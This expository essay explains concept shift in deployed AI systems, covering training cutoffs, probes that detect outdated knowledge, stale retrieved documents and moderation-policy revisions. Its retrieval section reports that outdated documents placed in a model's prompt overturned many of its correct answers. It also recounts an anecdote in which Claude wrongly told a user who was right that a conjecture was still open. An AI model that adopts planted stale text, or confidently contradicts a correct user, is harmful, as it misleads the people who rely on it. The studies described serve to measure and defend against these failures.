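In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rose with X within every environment, but a regression on X alone learned that Y falls as X rises. Adding a variable that carried information about U improved its predictions in new environments, and a model given U itself did best.

In a similar case with real data, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was right 70 percent of the time there and 61 percent in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added it and retrained the model using only West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

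This is the strongest case for the defence, although Cai and colleagues knew what was missing because they had removed it themselves. Shifts caused by missing information are probably common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequent changes in P(Y|X) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders (unobserved causes of both the inputs and the outcome).

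### Calibration data contain no future dates

Recording the hour works for the taxi question because the old data include taxis from both before and after 9 p.m. Recording education works because both states have people with and without degrees. Calendar dates never repeat, so old data cannot include examples from later dates.

Suppose the company assistant from the previous section has calibration data from 2025 and answers questions in 2026. Expense questions fall from 80 to 50 percent of the total, as before.

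| Input | Share in calibration | Share in deployment | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense question, no date | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Contract question, no date | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Expense question, 2025 | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| Contract question, 2025 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Expense question, 2026 | 0% | 50% | undefined |
| Contract question, 2026 | 0% | 50% | undefined |

If the input leaves out the date, every ratio exists, but the premise fails if the expenses policy changes. Adding the date restores the premise but gives every old example a weight of zero. Weighted conformal prediction would then have to give all the weight to the new question, whose score it treats as infinite, so the prediction set would always contain both "yes" and "no". The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues excludes this case because it requires the old and new inputs to overlap.

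Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, provide a way to measure what has happened. They define the total shift as the information that an example carries about whether it belongs to the training or the test data, and prove that

total shift = covariate shift + concept shift

Suppose two datasets of equal size contain only one yes/no question, repeated, and its correct answer reverses between them. The question alone gives no information about which dataset an example comes from, so covariate shift is 0 bits. Adding the answer identifies the dataset, so concept shift is 1 bit. If the date becomes part of the input, covariate shift is 1 bit and concept shift is 0, which leaves the total unchanged. One bit is the largest covariate shift possible between two datasets of equal size, and it occurs only when they share no inputs.

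No method can avoid this without further information. Suppose two companies have identical records for 2025 and identical questions in 2026, but on 1 January one of them reverses its answer to an expenses question. A method that uses only the old examples and the new questions must produce the same prediction sets for both companies. To reach 90 percent coverage on that question at each company, the sets must contain "yes" at least 90 percent of the time and "no" at least 90 percent of the time, so they must contain both at least 80 percent of the time. Knowing the date does not help, because it is the same at both companies.

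A developer will want to keep using the old contract questions, whose answers have not changed. Doing so means assuming that those answers are the same in 2026 as in 2025, which is the fixed-conditional premise again. For quantities that change slowly, the developer could instead assume that next month will resemble this month. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but including the date in the input is not evidence for either.

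Statisticians face the same limit when they apply an experiment's results to a different period. *TEA-Time* (2026) shows that reweighting can correct for a change in who takes part. However, reweighting cannot solve the problem if the treatment's effect on the same individual changes over time.

### A fact about the world or about the description?

In principle, one can always add an input variable that turns concept shift into covariate shift, so concept shift might seem to be a feature of the description and not of the world. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) makes a similar point about causal models. When one variable affects another only within a certain range, one can always define a yes/no variable that marks the range. Similarly, one could define a variable that is 0 while the old answer key is in force and 1 afterwards. Adding it to the input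 would remove any concept shift on paper, but its value would be 0 throughout the calibration data.

An experiment by Cai and colleagues on satellite images gives this view better support. The training images dated from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Using the decomposition, they attributed most of a standard model's loss in accuracy to changes in the images' features. They then used a method that learns features on which old and new images are hard to tell apart. Accuracy on the new images was no better, but they now attributed the loss mainly to a change in the relation between features and labels. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so the attribution changed because the features describing the images changed.

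In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that perceived drift depends on how an observer divides the data and not necessarily on the process that produced them. In their example, the mean of a measurement rises steadily from 0 to 10, but the averages of the first and second halves of the record differ by only about 5. This is a good reason to distrust the output of drift detectors, but it does not make drift itself depend on how the data are divided, since the mean rises wherever the record is split.

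On the other side, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by what has changed in the world. It uses structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and random noise. "Target drift" changes the function that produces Y, as when a patient becomes resistant to a drug and the same dose has less effect. "Confounder drift" changes only the distribution of another cause. For example, severely ill patients may be more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the observed relation between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before.

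Both kinds of drift can change P(Y|X) but call for different responses. Recording severity would deal with the second case, whereas drug resistance seems to require learning a new relation. If a doctor also measured resistance, though, the effect might be a fixed function of dose and resistance, and only resistance levels would have changed. So the causal classification also depends on which variables the model includes. Barboza and colleagues add that when a confounder is unobserved, observational data alone cannot establish that the causal effect has stayed the same.

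The most defensible view is that concept shift is a relation between the world and a particular input, X, and that for a deployed system X is only what the system receives. If the company assistant receives only the question, its old answer is wrong after the policy changes, and staff who rely on it do not get their money back. Someone who knows the policy can count it as part of the input and describe the case without concept shift, but this does not help the assistant until it receives the policy too.

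### Why a policy text differs from a date

A date alone doesn't show what has changed. A policy text contains the rule, and a new policy often resembles old ones. Suppose the assistant has worked under policies that limit taxi fares to £30, £40 and £60. If it compared fares with each limit correctly, it will probably do the same when the limit is £50. We have less reason to expect a correct response if the new policy covers only taxis that colleagues share and no earlier policy had such a clause.

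Weighting does not help with this generalisation, because the exact text of the new policy never occurred in the calibration data and the density ratio is therefore undefined, as it is for a new date. The developer could restore overlap with a coarser description that records only whether the fare is within the limit, since the old data contain many fares on both sides of it. But that description omits the clause about sharing, and the correct answer for a fare within the limit may have changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows by example that dropping parts of the input can destroy the covariate-shift property. Adding detail to the input makes a fixed conditional more plausible but overlap less likely.

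A developer therefore has to show that its assistant can apply unfamiliar policies, for example by testing it on policies kept out of training. The number of policies matters as well as the number of questions, because ten thousand questions under two policies provide only two examples of how the assistant copes with a policy. If the developer has tested it on nine policies and a tenth comes from the same process, there is at most a one in ten chance that its error rate will be higher on the tenth than on all the others. A policy written in response to something new, such as the first rule on paying for AI subscriptions, may not come from the same process.

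### When a fuller input helps

Let Z be a circumstance that the developer adds to the input, such as the hour or the policy. The formula for the mistake in a weighted error estimate then becomes

true error − weighted estimate = Σ Q(x, z) [Q(y|x, z) − P(y|x, z)] L(x, z, y)

The bracket is zero if the correct responses no longer change once Z is known. The weights exist only if every combination of x and z that occurs in deployment also occurs in calibration. Together these requirements make the estimate correct, but it could be a correct estimate of a high error rate. For the answers to improve, the system must also make proper use of Z. A fuller input therefore really helps under three conditions:

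1. The input records the circumstance that changes the correct response.
2. The calibration data cover the values this circumstance takes in deployment.
3. The system's response depends on the circumstance correctly.

The input needs to record the right circumstance. An assistant at a British station might use the weekday and the time to answer "Can I use my off-peak ticket on the 8 a.m. train?" It will often be wrong on bank holidays, when many off-peak tickets are valid all day. Recording bank holidays would fix this. A proxy, such as the number of trains running that day, might also work, since Reddy and colleagues found that variables informative about a hidden cause can help.

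Adding variables does not always bring the input closer to this condition, and Federici and colleagues show that it can create concept shift where there was none. Suppose a clinic predicts flu from age alone, and the relation between age and flu is stable. The clinic then adds temperature readings, but later replaces its thermometer with one that reads a degree higher. The same age and reading now imply a different chance of flu, unless the clinic also records which thermometer it used.

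The inputs alone cannot show whether anything relevant is still missing. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a partial check that compares the scores in a small labelled sample from deployment with the weighted scores from calibration. With enough data, a clear difference means that either P(Y|X) has changed or the weights are wrong, but the test does not show which.

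An ice cream seller can record the right circumstance and still lack data on some of its values. Suppose the seller predicts sales from the temperature, but all the records come from a summer that never went above 26°C. On a 36°C day, sales might be higher than ever, or people might stay indoors. The relation between temperature and sales need not have changed, but the seller has never seen this part of it. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing, so that winter data show no dependence at all. The paper points out that nobody can infer how a mechanism behaves outside the observed values without prior knowledge about how to extrapolate. Data from another context, such as the records of a seller in a hotter town, can sometimes supply that knowledge. The data must also cover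 combinations of circumstances. If every hot day in the records fell on a weekday, the seller can learn little from them about sales on a hot Sunday.

The response must depend on the circumstance correctly, as a recipe app shows. Half of the app's users have recorded a nut allergy, and the app must predict whether walnut cake is suitable for each user, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it ignores the allergy field, its best prediction is 0.5 for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25, whereas using the field correctly reduces the error to zero. *When Does Context Help?* (2026), a study of molecular property prediction, proves more generally that, under squared error, the best predictor that ignores the context does worse than the best one that uses it by the variance of the expected answer across contexts, averaged over inputs. In the app, the expected answer is 1 for half of the users and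 0 for the other half, so the variance is 0.25.

The app could also use the field badly, for example by rejecting recipes with nutmeg, which is not a nut. A developer can look for both faults by changing only the allergy, date or policy and checking that the answer changes exactly when it should. This requires knowing the correct answer in each case, which the developer can look up today for an allergy but not for a future date.

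## What happens when facts change after training?

A language model learns most of its facts from text that ends at some date, called the training cutoff. The answers stored in the model do not update when the world changes after that date.

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, which can be a poor guide to what the model knows. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked more than 30 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose questions that would have been hard to answer before the event, such as when an actor died, and then looked for dates after which a model's scores fell abruptly.

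| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Date of the fall in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

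Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on questions about events after February 2023, almost two years before its declared cutoff, and could answer hardly any about events after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different stages of training.

Each model had instructions to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of the questions about events after the last drop in its scores. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent and got most of the others wrong. Newer models have later cutoffs, but some delay is unavoidable because training and testing take time. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, four months after the cutoff date its developer gave.

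### Questions with and without a date

The question "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" is subject to concept shift because it contains no date, so its correct answer can change. "Who was the prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 August 2026?" has only one correct answer, Andy Burnham. This dated question satisfies the fixed-conditional premise, but it fails the overlap condition because calibration data from 2025 do not include it.

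A model may wrongly answer "Keir Starmer" whether or not a question about the UK prime minister gives a date. In a test set, the old label for the undated question is now wrong, but labels for dated questions stay correct. Keir Starmer will always have been prime minister on 1 August 2025, so the developer can keep the question about that date and add new ones about later dates.

Putting today's date in the prompt turns an undated question into a dated one. This helps only if the model uses the date correctly, and van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a model can use the date for one purpose and ignore it for another. They asked the model for the current year, and they also gave it phrases such as "In 1960 there" to see whether it continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". The model's implied current year is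 the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones.

In 13 models without instruction training, the current year implied by their verb tenses differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average. When the prompt specified a different current year, instruction-trained models stated that year 94.6 percent of the time, but their verb tenses implied it only 1.7 percent of the time. A model with "2026" in its prompt may therefore give the right year when asked and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future. The experiment tested verb tenses, so it does not show whether answers about prime ministers or medicines lag in the same way.

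### When the truth stays the same but the known answer changes

The correct response to a question can change even if the underlying fact does not. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial functions that turn n numbers into n numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space near a point, and the function can be reversed near any point where the determinant is not zero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the whole function. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the conjecture in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the 21st century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

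On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day, confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle. The conjecture is also false in higher dimensions but remains open in two, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

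The Jacobian conjecture was already false in 2025, but the best available answer to "Is the Jacobian conjecture true?" was that nobody knew. Since July 2026, the best answer has been "no, not in three or more dimensions". Labelers can use only what is known at the time, so a test set from June 2026 would mark "it is an open problem" as correct. This is concept shift if the answer key contains the best-supported answer at each time. If the key is instead defined as the truth, the old label was always an error, but nobody could have corrected it before the discovery.

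The two kinds of outdated answer differ in whether a better model could correct them without new data. No amount of reasoning in 2025 would have revealed who would be prime minister in August 2026. But the counterexample follows from mathematics that was already available, and checking it takes only a short calculation, so a sufficiently capable model could have found it.

Models can miss discoveries that have already been announced. A day or two after a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture was announced, a blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had previously believed the conjecture. According to *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open, then asked whether the user had a source. The blogger did not report which Claude model this was or whether it could search the web. This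 is only an anecdote, but it shows an unpleasant form of the error, in which the model corrects a user who is right.

### Can a model tell that a fact has changed?

A model trained in 2025 has no training data on later events, but its internal calculations might still contain signs that an answer is likely to be out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in six open models. They used Wikidata, a public database with dated records, to build 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organisation and who owns a company. Each question names a year. They counted a fact as changed if its answer in April 2026 differed from its answer at the model's cutoff.

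The study sorts answers into five main categories. In the example below, A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023 and C from 2023 onwards, and the question is who coaches it in 2026.

| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right person | Cutoff 2024, answer C |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | Cutoff 2024, answer A or B |
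| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | Cutoff 2022, answer A |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Cutoff 2022, answer B |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the record | Cutoff 2022, answer D |

Repeating the answer that was true at the training cutoff was the least common of the three errors on changed facts. The counts for the six models add up to 396 answers that named the holder at the cutoff, 454 that named someone who had left earlier and 2,139 that matched nobody in the record. Some of the unmatched names may reflect gaps in Wikidata or failures to recognise a spelling. Still, adding "as of my training cutoff" would have made only the 396 answers true.

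To look for signs of change inside the models, Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way from question to answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the hidden-state values, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the fact has changed. The researchers fitted the weights on 80 percent of the facts and tested the probe on the other 20 percent.

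They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question about a changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question about an unchanged one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. Earlier methods, which look for uncertainty, inconsistency or signs of falsehood, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

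These figures cover only questions about years after the cutoff. The probe's AUROC rose to between 0.94 and 0.98 when earlier years were included, probably because it could then use the year in the question as a clue.

The earlier methods do badly because models often give outdated answers confidently. A check that flagged only highly uncertain answers missed 55 percent of the outdated ones, and 31 percent of outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

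### Where the signal could come from

It may seem impossible for a model to contain information about a change that happened after its training. But some facts change more often than others, and a model can learn this from the past. If a fact changes ρ times a year on average, and changes arrive at a constant rate, the chance of at least one change within t years is

1 − e^(−ρt)

For the British prime minister, with six changes in about ten years, ρ is about 0.6, so an answer has a 45 percent chance of being out of date after one year and 70 percent after two. Elbadry and colleagues tested this formula on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. The formula uses nothing from inside the model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.709, well above the averages of the confidence-based methods. The probe reached 0.905 on the same facts, so it must use more than past turnover. The probe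 also reached 0.777 on facts with no earlier change on record, which the formula cannot rank.

Training text can also contain signs of a coming change. One of the study's questions was who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Llama-2 named Tom Wolf, although text from before its September 2022 cutoff already implied that he would be gone, because governors there may serve only two terms in a row and his second was due to end in January 2023. The probe's scores also fit this explanation. It reached 0.945 on facts whose holders appeared most often near dates or words such as "until" and "former" in a large public text collection, and 0.782 on facts whose holders appeared near them least often. That collection was only a stand-in for the models' own training data.

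Elbadry and colleagues also compared models with different cutoffs on facts that changed between the two dates. In every pair, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score, as it should, with a probability of at least 97.5 percent. They conclude that the signal depends on the model and not just on the question. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own list of changed facts, so some of the difference may come from the probes.

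A probe could help a developer who can check only some answers against an up-to-date source. In a simulation where the developer checks 20 percent of answers, random choice finds 20 percent of the outdated ones. Choosing by the model's uncertainty about its first word found 45 percent, the turnover formula found 49 percent, and the probe found 63 percent. A developer without access to the hidden states could get about two thirds of the probe's advantage over random choice by using turnover rates alone.

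The six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Larger models might encode more about future changes, but they might also use that information better in their answers, so that their remaining errors would mostly involve unpredictable changes. Probes are also harder to train for new models, because training requires examples of facts that have changed since the cutoff, and few exist when a model has just come out. A probe trained on other kinds of fact may help, since probes tested on a kind they had not seen reached 0.82 on average.

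### Retraining and editing

The most thorough way to update a model is to train it on newer text. Pęzik and colleagues say this is often impractical for large models. They also consider it risky because a network can lose old knowledge or abilities as it learns new material, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Major updates are therefore rare.

New training data also contain plenty of old text, since a web crawl from 2026 includes pages from many earlier years. Pęzik and colleagues cite work that traced the lag between stated and effective cutoffs partly to this old text. A recent change may appear on only a few pages, while the fact it replaced appears on thousands.

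Models can lag behind changes in medical advice. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked 12 models about recommendations that medical authorities had reversed. The models answered 88 to 100 percent of questions correctly on 33 reversals that long predated training, and 61 to 90 percent on 87 recent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 percent on the older reversals and 89 percent on the recent ones, while GPT-4o scored 100 and 76 percent. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

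Knowledge editing, a cheaper approach, changes a model's weights to replace particular facts. Elbadry and colleagues point out that someone must first identify which facts are out of date. An edit may also fail to update everything that depends on the fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the weights of eight models to change the year implied by their verb tenses. The implied year moved to within six years of the target, but the year the models stated when asked hardly changed. Further training on text with altered years made the implied year match the target in only one of eight models.

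Replacing the name of one office-holder should be easier than updating the current year, which affects far more of a model's output than most facts do. But a new prime minister also changes the answers to questions about who lives at 10 Downing Street, who appoints the cabinet and which job Andy Burnham holds.

### Looking facts up

A system can also look up information when a question arrives. In retrieval-augmented generation, it searches a collection of documents or the web and puts what it finds into the model's prompt. The developer can update the documents without changing the model. Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period. Vu and colleagues built FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change, and found that search results helped models answer them.

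Retrieval can fail because the system doesn't search. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, without web access, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds, although the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. Nothing in the question suggests that the answer might have changed, so even a system with a search tool might not use it. Searching only when the model seems unsure also misses many outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues tested four models, with searches for 20 percent of questions. On average, the best confidence-based rule caught 34 percent of outdated answers, compared with 66 percent for the probe.

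A search can also return a document that is no longer valid. Ahmed and colleagues studied what happens when it does, using 317 reversals in medicine, law, software interfaces and the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the 2024 decision in which the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a precedent under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. For each reversal, they had a current and an outdated document, both based on official sources.

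The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without help, added the outdated document, and counted how many answers stopped being correct. They tested two small open models on medical questions. When the prompt was neutrally worded and gave only the document's year and recommendation, 30 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37 percent from Qwen2.5 7B stopped being correct. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent.

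The next table gives the results by domain. The four open models, which have 7 to 72 billion parameters, were told to follow the document.

| Domain | Number of reversals | Correct answers lost, four open models | Correct answers lost, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 87 | 66–91% | 74 of 83 |
| Law | 100 | 20–62% | 12 of 46 |
| Software interfaces | 60 | 17–35% | 2 of 18 |
| Platform policy | 70 | 41–54% | 2 of 15 |

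A model that answers a question correctly on its own can still get it wrong when given an outdated document. Without a document, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of questions correctly in every domain. Adding one outdated document overturned 89 percent of its correct medical answers.

A model that follows a document on request may only be doing what the prompt asks. The rates of 30 and 37 percent under neutral wording are better evidence of misplaced trust, but they come from small models, and the study does not compare neutral and instructed wording for GPT-5.5. The software results are more encouraging. Software also has an additional safeguard, because a program that calls a function its library has removed will usually fail when someone runs it, while outdated medical advice looks much like current advice.

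Retrieval works well when it finds the right document. When models received the current medical document instead of the outdated one, no correct answer became wrong, and the open models corrected 97 to 100 percent of their earlier mistakes. One remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that weighted a document's relevance and recency equally, with a small bonus for explicit statements that it replaced earlier advice. When every document had the correct date, the rule lowered the share of correct answers that became wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but 53 to 61 percent still became wrong. When the dates were wrong, the rule never picked the current document.

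Warning signs did not reliably help the models either. When asked separately about the documents' status, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still failed to answer 35 of the 53 questions it had previously got right.

### Why an end date works where a publication date does not

A document from 2019 may be obsolete in 2026 or may still be the best advice available. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well models judge which is the case, using 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. For each reversal, a model saw the same old document, question and two answer options twice. Only the date on which it was supposed to answer changed, from a time when the document was valid to a time when it was not.

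The gap is the share of old answers before the change minus the share after it. A model that always switched at the right time would have a gap of 1, and one that ignored the date would have a gap of 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
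| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, even the large models hardly distinguished between the two situations. Doing so required information about when the replacement appeared, which may be missing from their training data. Once the prompt states that the advice applied until, say, March 2023, the model only has to check whether the question is dated later. The large models do this almost perfectly, while the small ones often fail even when the prompt includes the end date.

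Experiments on the models' internals support this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question and copied the hidden state at that date from one run into the other. In the large models, this transferred most of the preference for the old or the new answer, whereas copying the state at the document's publication date had almost no effect. Some of the network parts involved also help with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The test used at most 20 questions per model, all of which the model already switched answers on correctly.

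An end date also helps with overlap, because a developer can replace the calendar date with a variable that records whether the document was still valid when the question arrived. Old data can include both valid and expired documents. If the system handles new documents like old ones with the same status, its past results on expired documents are useful evidence of how it will handle documents that expire later.

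The end date has to come from someone who knows that the advice has changed, since nobody writing a guideline in 2019 could have known that it would expire in March 2023. A medical body that replaces a guideline can mark the old one as withdrawn on the same day, but copies on other websites may stay unmarked for years. A system that finds one of these copies has only the publication date to help it judge whether the advice is still current.

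## What happens when norms and policies change?

When an institution revises a policy, it chooses the date when the old answers stop being correct and can announce it in advance. If a platform bans ticket resale from 1 March, a post offering to sell two spare tickets is acceptable on 28 February and a violation on 1 March.

A policy revision is the easiest kind of concept shift to isolate because researchers can label the same posts under the old rules and again under the new ones. Any loss of accuracy must then come from the changed labels. When a prime minister leaves office, by contrast, people also start asking different questions, so a test on real traffic mixes the effect of new answers with the effect of new inputs. Developers also don't have to wait for new traffic after a policy revision, since moderators can relabel old posts as soon as they have the new policy.

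### An experiment with 50,000 posts

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 50,000 public posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform also known as RedNote. The platform wants to limit posts that set men and women against each other. Twenty expert moderators labeled the posts as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk.

Safety experts then wrote four exemptions to simulate a policy revision, covering sadness or frustration without hostility, constructive advice, legal or safety information, and factual accounts of one individual. A woman's truthful account of how an ex-boyfriend treated her could move to a lower risk level if she did not generalise about men. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total, without changing the posts.

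One system tested was a language model fine-tuned (trained further) for this task. Averaged over the four levels, its precision fell from 77.2 to 65.1 percent and its recall from 76.6 to 65.6 percent. Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that receive it.

A model that kept giving its old answers after the revision would have done about as badly. Suppose it was right on 77 percent of posts before the revision. The labels stayed the same for 80 percent of posts, and if the model is still right on 77 percent of those, its overall accuracy is about 62 percent. It would be slightly higher because a few of the model's old mistakes would happen to match the new labels.

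The same arithmetic applies to a statistical guarantee. If prediction sets had 90 percent coverage under the old policy and a revision changed a fifth of the labels, coverage could fall to 72 percent. It would fall less if some of the sets already contained the new label.

### An editable library of cases

Lu and colleagues propose a system called CaseLaw, which stores the labels outside the model. It classifies a new post in three steps:

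1. A model called NoteCap extracts the main claim, the topic and the passages most likely to matter for moderation.
2. The system converts this description into an embedding and finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a human decides.

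After a policy revision, moderators search the library for cases that the new rules might affect and correct their labels. NoteCap and the embedding model stay the same, because the content of the posts has not changed. CaseLaw's precision and recall were only one or two percentage points lower after the revision.

| System | What it had to go on | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
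|---|---|---|---|
| General model without examples | The policy in its prompt | 49.8 → 45.9% | 49.8 → 46.1% |
| General model with fixed examples | Similar posts with their old labels | 64.9 → 54.1% | 64.9 → 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | Policy information during training | 77.2 → 65.1% | 76.6 → 65.6% |
| Class-RAG, an earlier retrieval system | The policy and similar posts from an editable library | 79.5 → 66.0% | 78.6 → 66.1% |
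| CaseLaw | Similar posts with their revised labels | 84.6 → 82.9% | 83.9 → 82.8% |

The comparison favours CaseLaw because it used the revised labels. The paper does not report whether the fine-tuned model was given the new policy, or whether anyone edited Class-RAG's library. It also does not test the fine-tuned model after retraining on the same revised labels, which would be the most informative comparison. The experiment therefore shows that outdated labels reduce accuracy and that correcting them in a library works, but not that a library is more accurate than retraining. A library should still be quicker to update.

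The library also has to be large. CaseLaw's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.8 percent with 40,000 cases but only 64.0 percent with 1,000. If the exemptions affected the same share of cases in the library as in the whole dataset, moderators had to relabel about 8,000 cases. All four authors work for Xiaohongshu, which gave them access to expert moderators that many platforms lack. They also tested their own system on their company's data.

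### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier can also take the policy text as part of its input, so an operator can change the rules by editing that text. This can restore the premise that the correct output for a given input stays fixed, but the answers improve only if the classifier applies the policy correctly.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that work this way, reasoning about a message under whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3 percent of texts and GPT-5 on 43.2 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The scoring is strict. If there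 were five policies and errors were independent, a model would need to be right about 86 percent of the time on each policy to reach 46 percent overall.

A classifier may ignore the policy in its prompt partly because it can often guess the label without it. Most hate speech policies prohibit roughly the same things, so a model that has learned what hate speech usually looks like will do well on most of them. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, removed this shortcut by writing policies that ranged from very permissive to very strict and training a model on the same texts labelled under each. A microaggression might violate one hate speech policy but not another that prohibits only violent threats, so the model has to read the policy to label it correctly under both.

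CoPE has 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. On texts and policy versions it had not seen in training, it reached an F1 score of 91 percent for hate speech, compared with 87 percent for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. The two tied at 88 percent on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE scored 73 percent and GPT-4o scored 30 percent, because GPT-4o missed most of the violations. The new policy versions covered the same seven topics as the training policies, so the test does not show how CoPE would handle a policy on a new subject.

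The training method also needs policies that leave little room for judgement. Chakrabarti and colleagues rewrote each policy in different words, labelled texts under both versions and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 90 percent. They avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, but many real policies contain such rules. A ban on misleading advertisements, for example, requires a moderator to know the facts about the product.

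In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tested how a change of verdict affects accuracy. Their classifier, developed at the Chinese company Ant Group, handles both text and images. The test has 2,000 examples, divided equally among four situations.

| Verdict under the usual rules | Verdict under the rules supplied | Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | SingGuard with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
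| Safe | Safe | 94% | 92% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 74% | 72% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe, under a new rule | 52% | 76% |
| Safe | Unsafe, under a new rule | 38% | 57% |

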